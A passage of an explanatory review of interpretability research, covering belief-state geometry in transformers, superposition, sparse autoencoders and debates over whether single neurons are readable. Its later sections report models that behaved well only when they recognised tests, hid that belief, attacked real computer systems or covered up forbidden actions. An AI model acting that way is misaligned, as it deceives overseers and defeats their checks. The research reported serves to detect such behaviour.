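In the two-state example, an A first raises the probability of state 1 by 0.3. Each possible change of state then multiplies this correction by 0.8, to 0.24, 0.192 and so on, because old evidence says less about the present. Adding the corrections gives these results:

| Symbols seen | Exact probability of state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
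|---|---|---|
| A | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| A, B | 0.433 | 0.452 |
| A, A | 0.835 | 0.932 |
| A, A, A | 0.862 | 1.086 |

The approximation is good for mixed evidence. When the evidence all points the same way, it overshoots because each correction is calculated independently of the others, and the last value is not a valid probability.

For Mess3, the theory predicts that the influence of a symbol n steps back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer's attention weights, which depended on distance and hardly at all on the symbols themselves. The vectors the head moved pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one for each symbol. Between attention and the MLP, the activations formed a different fractal from the one for exact beliefs, and its shape closely matched the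 one predicted by the approximate formula. The MLP then reshaped it into the fractal for exact beliefs, but Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a full mathematical description of that step.

The theory also predicts when one attention head is too few. If x is above 1/3, the process is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to any particular other state, and 1 − 3x is negative. Evidence that the process was in a state one step ago is then evidence against it being there now, and the sign alternates with each further step back. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. Transformers with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Those with two heads used one for the positive terms and the other for the negative terms.

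Other studies disagree about whether transformers carry out the full update. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that attention in a small transformer summarises a limited window of recent symbols. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested a transformer on sequences up to 2.5 times as long as its training sequences and concluded that it had learned a recursive procedure. These accounts can be hard to tell apart when old evidence fades quickly. With x = 0.15, one of the settings Piotrowski and colleagues used, a symbol eight steps back has less than 1 per cent of its original weight, so a window of eight gives almost the same answer as the whole history.

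### Processes made of independent parts

A belief over n hidden states varies in n − 1 dimensions, and this number grows quickly when a process has several parts. Five independent parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about the parts need two dimensions each, or 10 in total. If the parts remain independent given the symbols seen, the separate beliefs lose no information, because multiplying their probabilities gives the joint ones.

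Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network learns separate beliefs about independent processes or one joint belief. They ran five small processes side by side and turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input indicated that there were five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, close to the 10 that separate beliefs would need and far below the 135 needed for a joint belief. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the finding.

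Researchers found the subspace for each part by varying that part's outputs while keeping the other four fixed. The subspaces overlapped heavily before training and were nearly perpendicular afterwards. The separation was already present in the embedding table, before any attention layer. Networks also kept the parts separate when some parts influenced others, as long as the tokens still allowed an observer to update the belief about each part separately.

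In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, so beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and separate beliefs no longer capture everything. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded to capture the correlations. Training seems to favour separate parts at first even when this makes predictions worse, perhaps because the parts are easier to learn than the correlations between them. This result is more hopeful than the one from the entangled network that drew a skull, but the data here came from separable parts, which may be rare elsewhere.

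### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers can't calculate the exact beliefs to compare with a model's activations. They can instead give a language model data from a known source. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) showed that when Llama-3.2-1B was given lists of random numbers, its activations encoded both the average and the spread of the numbers along curved surfaces. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on the new value but took about 300 tokens to return to the right spread. Moving activations in a straight line between those for the two averages made the predicted spread too wide, so the linear maps that work for Mess3 may not be enough here.

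Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to text. While a language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, usually keeping the same direction from one token to the next and occasionally switching to a neighbouring one. A smaller transformer then learned from the text alone. A linear map from its activations to the exact beliefs about the direction had an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, against 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer. A transformer trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven scored almost as well (R² = 0.41), so most of the result comes from recognising the eight directions. The gap between the two transformers disappeared on text before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help,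 which is what one would expect if the transformer trained on the ring had learned how the direction changes. Jerpelea did not test whether the model uses these beliefs.

Evidence from ordinary text is much thinner. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, compared models' logits across many prompts and continuations. They could approximate a model's output on one prompt by combining its outputs on unrelated prompts, which suggests that relatively few numbers summarise what a prompt implies about its continuation. This is compatible with belief states but doesn't show what those numbers represent.

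Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Five of 13 candidates passed a test that required position within the shape to predict the next token better than any single feature did. One of the five, which seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, also scored highest when Levinson tried to steer the model with it. But it passed the prediction test only near the corners, not in the interior, where the model would be uncertain between the options and a belief state should help most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

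## Storing more features than dimensions, and dictionaries that separate them

The network trained on five independent processes had more dimensions than it needed, so it could keep its representations of them nearly perpendicular. A language model probably has to represent far more properties than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions contains at most m perpendicular directions, so any further features have to overlap with others. For several years, researchers' main hope of undoing this superposition was the sparse autoencoder.

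### Which features a small network stores

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input x was a list of n invented features. A feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list into m numbers and then tried to recover it:

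h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, so the entry in row i and column j of WᵀW is the amount by which feature j leaks into the reading of feature i. The loss was the squared error for each feature, weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were dense, but as they became sparser, it stored more features than it had dimensions. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones last.

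The trade-off can be worked out exactly for two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. The network can drop the second feature and always guess its average. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. When only one feature is active, the ReLU then recovers both values perfectly. When both are active they partly cancel, and each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average losses are

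dropping the second feature: I(p/3 − p²/4)

sharing the dimension: (1 + I)p²/6

Sharing a dimension is better when p < 4I/(2 + 5I), where p is the probability that each feature is active and I is the importance of the second feature relative to the first. If the features are equally important, sharing is better when each is active less than 57 per cent of the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16 per cent, because sharing also makes the first feature harder to read accurately. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, the trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, letting it share a dimension and giving it the dimension to itself.

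### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, and two dimensions, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.309. The others are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.809. If every vector has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the readings are:

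| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| After a bias of −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | −1.118 | −1.118 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes negative interference without lowering the active feature's reading. Removing the positive interference requires a negative bias, which lowers that reading to 0.691. The trained networks had vectors longer than 1, which compensates for this. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, a feature with value 1 comes out as exactly 1 and its neighbours still read zero. But smaller values come out too low: 0.5 becomes 0.276, and anything under 0.309 becomes zero. The trained networks had only a slight negative bias, which lets some interference through but distorts small values less.

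The pentagon can fail badly when two non-adjacent features are active at once. With vectors of length 1 and a bias of −0.309, suppose features 1 and 3 both have the value 1. Each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero, while feature 2, between them, gets 0.309. The output therefore omits both features that are present and includes one that isn't. At a density of 5 per cent, only about 2 per cent of inputs have more than one active feature, so the error hardly matters. At a density of 50 per cent, 81 per cent of inputs would have more than one.

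Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, and if both have the value 1, both come out as exactly 1. This helps to explain what happened when Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together. The networks stored those features in perpendicular directions where there was room, and otherwise side by side. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposing directions.

To see how larger networks divide up their space, Elhage and colleagues calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. This is the squared length of the feature's vector divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the vectors, including itself. Each feature in a pentagon gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5 of a dimension. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values, such as 1/2 for pairs of opposite vectors, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.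 Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model, but thought superposition itself was more likely to occur in real networks.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they might seem. If two features are stored along (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore define superposition by overlapping directions that a decoder can still read, without reference to neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons.

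### Computing with features that overlap

The network described so far only has to reproduce its input. Real layers also combine features into new ones, which is harder when the features share dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a layer can compute absolute values for more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can compute one absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features this way. They trained a 40-neuron layer on 100 features, and when the features were sparse enough, it computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 of them.

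One trick the networks used was to share a neuron unequally. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and feeds the first output with weight ½ and the second with weight 2. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the neuron's value is 0.5, so the second output gets the correct value of 1 and the first gets a false 0.25. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's value is 2, so the first output gets the correct value of 1 but the second gets a false 4. A single inhibiting neuron corrects this larger error by pushing the second output far below zero whenever x₁ would cause it, and the final ReLU then sets the negative value to zero.

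Theorists mostly study a logical version of the problem, in which a layer receives m features that are each on or off and must compute which pairs are on together. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a solution for sparse inputs that uses far fewer neurons. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are on. The average output of all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B then indicates whether both are on. If they are, all of these neurons fire. If A is on with some other feature C instead, only the few whose subsets also include C fire, and the average stays low. The number of neurons grows roughly as m to the power 2/3, which for 1,000 features is 100, before constants and logarithmic factors.

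In that construction the answers can be read from the neurons, but they are not yet in a form that another layer of the same kind could use. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, required the inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition. They proved that such a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ output features, and they built one that comes close to this limit. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons, so the gap between storing and computing is exponential.

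A counting argument gives the lower bound for a network that makes no errors. A network of fixed design can perform different tasks only if its weights differ, so it needs at least as many settings of the weights as there are tasks. For example, if each task is to output 1,000 features in a particular order, there are 1,000! tasks, and specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. With one bit per weight, a single square weight matrix would have to be at least 93 × 93. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that sometimes make mistakes. They conclude that the number of weights is a good guide to how many features a network computes.

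The theorem covers families of logical tasks and doesn't establish how many features any particular language model has. The number of dimensions needed also depends on how success is defined. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a single layer with random feature directions and found that keeping the expected number of errors near zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability. This is because the outputs share the same readings, so a rare input can cause errors in many of them at once. If one input in a million causes two million errors, the average is two errors per input even though 99.9999 per cent of inputs have none.

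### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy model, researchers know the features because they invented them. In a language model they have only the activations, and they need to find the directions as well as the strengths. A sparse autoencoder attempts both. It takes an activation h, computes a long list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

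The list f usually has many more entries than h has dimensions. Each column of W_d, normally fixed at length 1, is the direction of one dictionary feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features, or strong ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

The pentagon shows why the second term is needed. When feature 1 is active on its own, h = (1, 0). A dictionary with the five correct directions could reconstruct this as 1 times feature 1, or as 1.618 times feature 2 plus 1.618 times feature 5. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.236 in the second. The penalty therefore favours the single-feature description, which is the true one. If the true features were dense, the description with the lowest penalty would often be wrong.

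Penalising feature strengths to keep descriptions sparse makes them less accurate. For one feature of true strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where f is the estimated strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 comes out as 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 disappears. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions that are easier for researchers to read but reproduce the activation less accurately. Some later designs fix the number of active features instead, which avoids the shrinkage but still discards whatever those features don't capture.

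The choice of encoder also limits how many features can be active at once and still be read back. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map can read back every combination of active features only if the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as the square of the number active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each activation need the dimensions to grow only in proportion to the number of active features times a logarithm. A sparse autoencoder uses one linear map and a simple threshold, which makes it fast enough to run on billions of activations, but it may misread some that a slower search could decode.

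### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team gave the first detailed demonstration of the method, on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. The individual neurons were hard to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the team's rubric, which, according to Cammarata, meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The dictionary's features were easier to interpret, and the team could use them for some basic circuit analysis.

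A year later, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. Adler and Shavit recount that the team identified about twelve million interpretable features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. The team thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of a complete set.

These results showed that the method scales and that many of the features it finds have recognisable meanings. But even a dictionary with millions of such features can leave out much of what the model uses.

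### What the model loses

One way to measure what the reconstruction ĥ misses is to substitute it for the model's activation h and run the later layers. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several dictionaries, whose errors can add up.

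Papers on sparse autoencoders often made the damage look smaller by reporting the share of the loss recovered. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 when researchers set the activation to zero and to 2.4 when they insert a dictionary. The dictionary recovers (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 95 per cent of the loss. Yet lowering the loss from 2.4 to 2.0 by ordinary training might take an enormous amount of extra computing, because each further reduction requires more computing than the last. Bushnaq also pointed out that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even nine-tenths, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

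In replies to Bushnaq's post, Leo Gao basically agreed and called the zero-ablation comparison misleading, but also wanted a measure of how well people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do properly, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. The estimate is rough and applies to the dictionaries of 2024, so the exact factor shouldn't carry much weight. But the comparison in terms of computing power is sound, and it is more informative than a percentage measured against a zero-ablated model.

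### Features that split and merge

A dictionary's features also depend on its size. Suppose a model stores "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions a and d, each of length 1, so that its activation for a sentence about a dog is a + d. A dictionary with separate entries for the two describes this with strengths of 1 and 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary that instead uses a single entry along a + d for dogs needs a strength of only 1.414. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training leads to the one with the lower penalty. The "animal" entry then responds to other animals but not to dogs, which researchers call absorption. Using that entry to detect animals would miss every dog, even though its most active examples would all be animals.

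A larger dictionary can replace "dog" with separate entries for poodles and sheepdogs, which is called feature splitting. A dictionary that is too small may merge features that often occur together into one entry, which is called hedging. Shi and colleagues list splitting, absorption and hedging among the documented failures of the method. Retraining the same dictionary from a different random start can also produce different features.

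Splitting is a serious problem if the aim is to list a model's own parts, because the number of entries reflects a choice by the researcher and the loss function has no term that rewards matching the units the model computes with. It is less worrying if the aim is to explore the model, since "poodle" and "dog" are both reasonable things to find.

### Comparisons with random directions and ordinary probes

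High interpretability scores aren't conclusive either. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions in sparse autoencoders close to their random starting values. These dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The texts that activate a random direction most strongly may well have something in common, and a short description can then predict some of the direction's activity. If nearly random directions score almost as well as trained ones, a good score isn't evidence that training found the model's own directions. This doesn't mean that trained dictionaries contain only noise, but researchers need to report a random dictionary's score alongside the trained one's, as with probes.

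Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether the features were useful for anything else. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't say what the improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an imperfect one to be good enough.

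The team learned more from tasks with a measurable outcome. It had predicted that a probe built from a few dictionary features would work better than other probes on data unlike its training data, because the features would correspond to real concepts. This was mostly false. Dictionaries also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. These tasks test how useful dictionaries are as tools, and a dictionary might describe a model correctly without making a better detector. But the prediction about new data followed from the idea that the features were the model's own concepts, so its failure is also evidence against that idea.

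Sparse autoencoders still have defenders, and even critics such as Nanda, Engels and colleagues found them useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. An ordinary probe can't do this, because researchers have to name the property before they train the probe. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. Individual features can also pass causal tests. Tiwari and colleagues flipped a model's answers by ablating features that it relied on. The evidence against sparse autoencoders is strongest against claims that a dictionary is complete, or that it is the only correct one.

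### From complete decomposition to nearer goals

Elhage and colleagues first wanted to list all of a model's features because they hoped the list would let researchers make claims about everything the model might do, for example that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. They considered training models without superposition, which they expected to greatly reduce performance, and finding the features of an ordinary model after training. Most later work looks for features in ordinary trained models, including work on transcoders, which use sparse features to represent what an MLP layer computes.

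Even a perfect dictionary would not show which connections between features are useful. In the pentagon network, the ideal computation passes each feature only to its own output, but the matrix WᵀW also connects every feature to the other four, with weights of 0.309 and −0.809. These interference weights serve no purpose and exist only because the feature directions overlap. On a single input, researchers can ignore all connections from inactive features. To read a circuit from the weights that holds for every input, they need to tell useful connections from accidental ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue for such global analysis. Avoiding it was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time.

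In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the change partly to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders and partly to new opportunities created by rapid progress in AI. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, but partial understanding had already been useful. The team planned to choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and to measure its progress on tasks where it could clearly fail.

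Its leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. They could do this without a list of the model's other directions.

The post's authors said that they couldn't rule out success for more ambitious work and didn't want all of it to stop, but some readers still objected. One commenter argued that choosing research by its foreseeable impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned for the effects of theirs. Another thought that the approach had dominated the field for years even though its failure was predictable.

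Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with dictionaries. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

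The two announcements are decisions about where to put effort, and neither includes a proof that complete decomposition is impossible. But both teams had been among the most committed to that older goal and had several years of direct experience with it.

Some of Anthropic's newer tools turn activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Together, the two copies form an autoencoder with a paragraph of text in the middle, where a sparse autoencoder has a list of feature strengths. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards only the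 reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

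## Can single neurons be read? From InceptionV1 to Qwen3.6

Sparse autoencoders are worth using only if a network's own neurons are poor units to study. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014, led many researchers to believe that they are. In October 2026, one of the people who had made that case argued that they had misread the evidence.

### How InceptionV1 detects curves and cars

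InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same neuron to every patch. The neuron has separate weights for each position in the patch, so it can respond to one feature positioned above another.

*Zoom In* followed these weights from layer to layer. A curve detector has positive weights from line detectors and simpler curve detectors that fit along its curve, and negative weights from curve detectors that bend the other way. Several layers later, a car detector combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows at the top of the patch raise its activation and windows at the bottom lower it, while wheels do the reverse. With invented weights of 1 and −1, windows above wheels would score 2, a car on its roof would score −2, and windows filling the whole patch would score 0.

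Other neurons responded to several unrelated things. One in a later layer responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. The car detector connected strongly to several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saved neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so the network could store "car" across the dog neurons and recover it later. They called this superposition, two years before Elhage and colleagues produced it in toy models.

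### A different reading of the same neurons

Cammarata worked on *Zoom In* and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, he revisits both examples. Storing a car across dog neurons helps only if some later neuron reads the combination, and Cammarata says that none does. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

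More of the old evidence came from InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated things in one neuron because they run short of neurons, since the smallest versions would then have mixed them most.

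This is the strongest part of the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. But the network sorts pictures into only about 1,000 categories, and a language model must represent far more. The 99 per cent figure also depends on what the person examining a neuron accepts as an interpretation.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. But a chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a determined interpreter could find one for any neuron. Watching the neuron during training is a better check, because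 the links should appear in the order the explanation requires.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Neurons in recent language models are a little more complicated than those in the original transformer. Each takes two readings of the residual stream h, known as the gate and the up reading, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z for large positive values and close to zero for very negative ones. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is its output direction. If the gate reading is 3 and the up reading is −2, then a = 2.86 × (−2) = −5.72, and the neuron moves the stream in the direction opposite to w. It can therefore do one job when a is positive and another when a is negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

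In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all changed in between, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the neurons themselves.

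Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent depends on where one sets the cutoff. Neurons activate weakly for looser associations; a neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds a little to other voyages and to steam engines. Tools can also make a neuron look harder to interpret than it is. Some of the texts that activated the *Titanic* neuron seemed unrelated to ships, but the next word was often "boat". The tool did not show this because it used only the text before the activation.

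### What the Qwen3.6 measurements test

A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic measurements of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This mixture-of-experts model splits each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. So the model's prediction at any one token depends mostly on a small share of those neurons. The test doesn't show that these neurons have a meaning we can describe, and an average over ordinary text can hide damage to rarely used abilities. A small rise in loss can also be equivalent to a large reduction in training, as it was for sparse autoencoders.

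AI research agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this comparison easy. If a neuron fired only for ski resorts in Colorado, the description "Colorado" would do very well, because random text hardly ever mentions the state. When a neuron rarely fires, a judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of the passages where it fires and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly pick out 4,995 others.

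In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and measured how much of the damage they could undo using activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. These predicted activations undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. If ablation did 10 units of damage and a perfect simulation could undo 8, the predicted activations would undo about 5.8.

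This is the most informative of the measures, since a vague description wouldn't give the right strength at the right token. It covers only strong activations, but neurons had most of their influence through activations above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. The 73 per cent figure doesn't show how the errors would add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

Agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A neuron with two unrelated roles could pass this test even if its description covered only one. Tigges and colleagues looked for second roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later ones used it, then grouping each neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one group that accounted for almost all of the causal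 effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

### Replies to the essay

Some researchers were enthusiastic about the essay, and one called it a major moment in scientific history, but others were sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises coverage in which Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*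 (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, because someone might know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

These combinations get larger as models grow. The research group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, it measured how many neurons the model has to keep on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, the same rise as in Goodfire's test. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has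 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The three other families of dense models, which have no experts, followed the same pattern:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
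| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves something out. Qwen3.6 has a shared expert in each layer that processes every token, and Goodfire's test didn't touch it. In each layer, the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. A fairer ranking of all the neurons together brings this down to 12 per cent, which is still quite sparse.

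The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert that receives only certain kinds of token can't respond to any others. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. It also plans to test the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, but hasn't done so yet.

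### Circuits made of neurons

A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons than a model's predictions as a whole. Transluce, a research lab, reported this in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay. In the published version, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject.

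They used pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". Let m be the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. The score of a neuron is

score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the two prompts, and the gradient ∂m/∂a estimates how much m would change if the activation rose slightly. In an ordinary gradient, the model's nonlinear steps make this estimate unreliable. Arora and colleagues therefore calculated it in a copy of the model that treats each of those steps as linear near the current prompt. They took the neurons with the highest scores and tested them in the original model.

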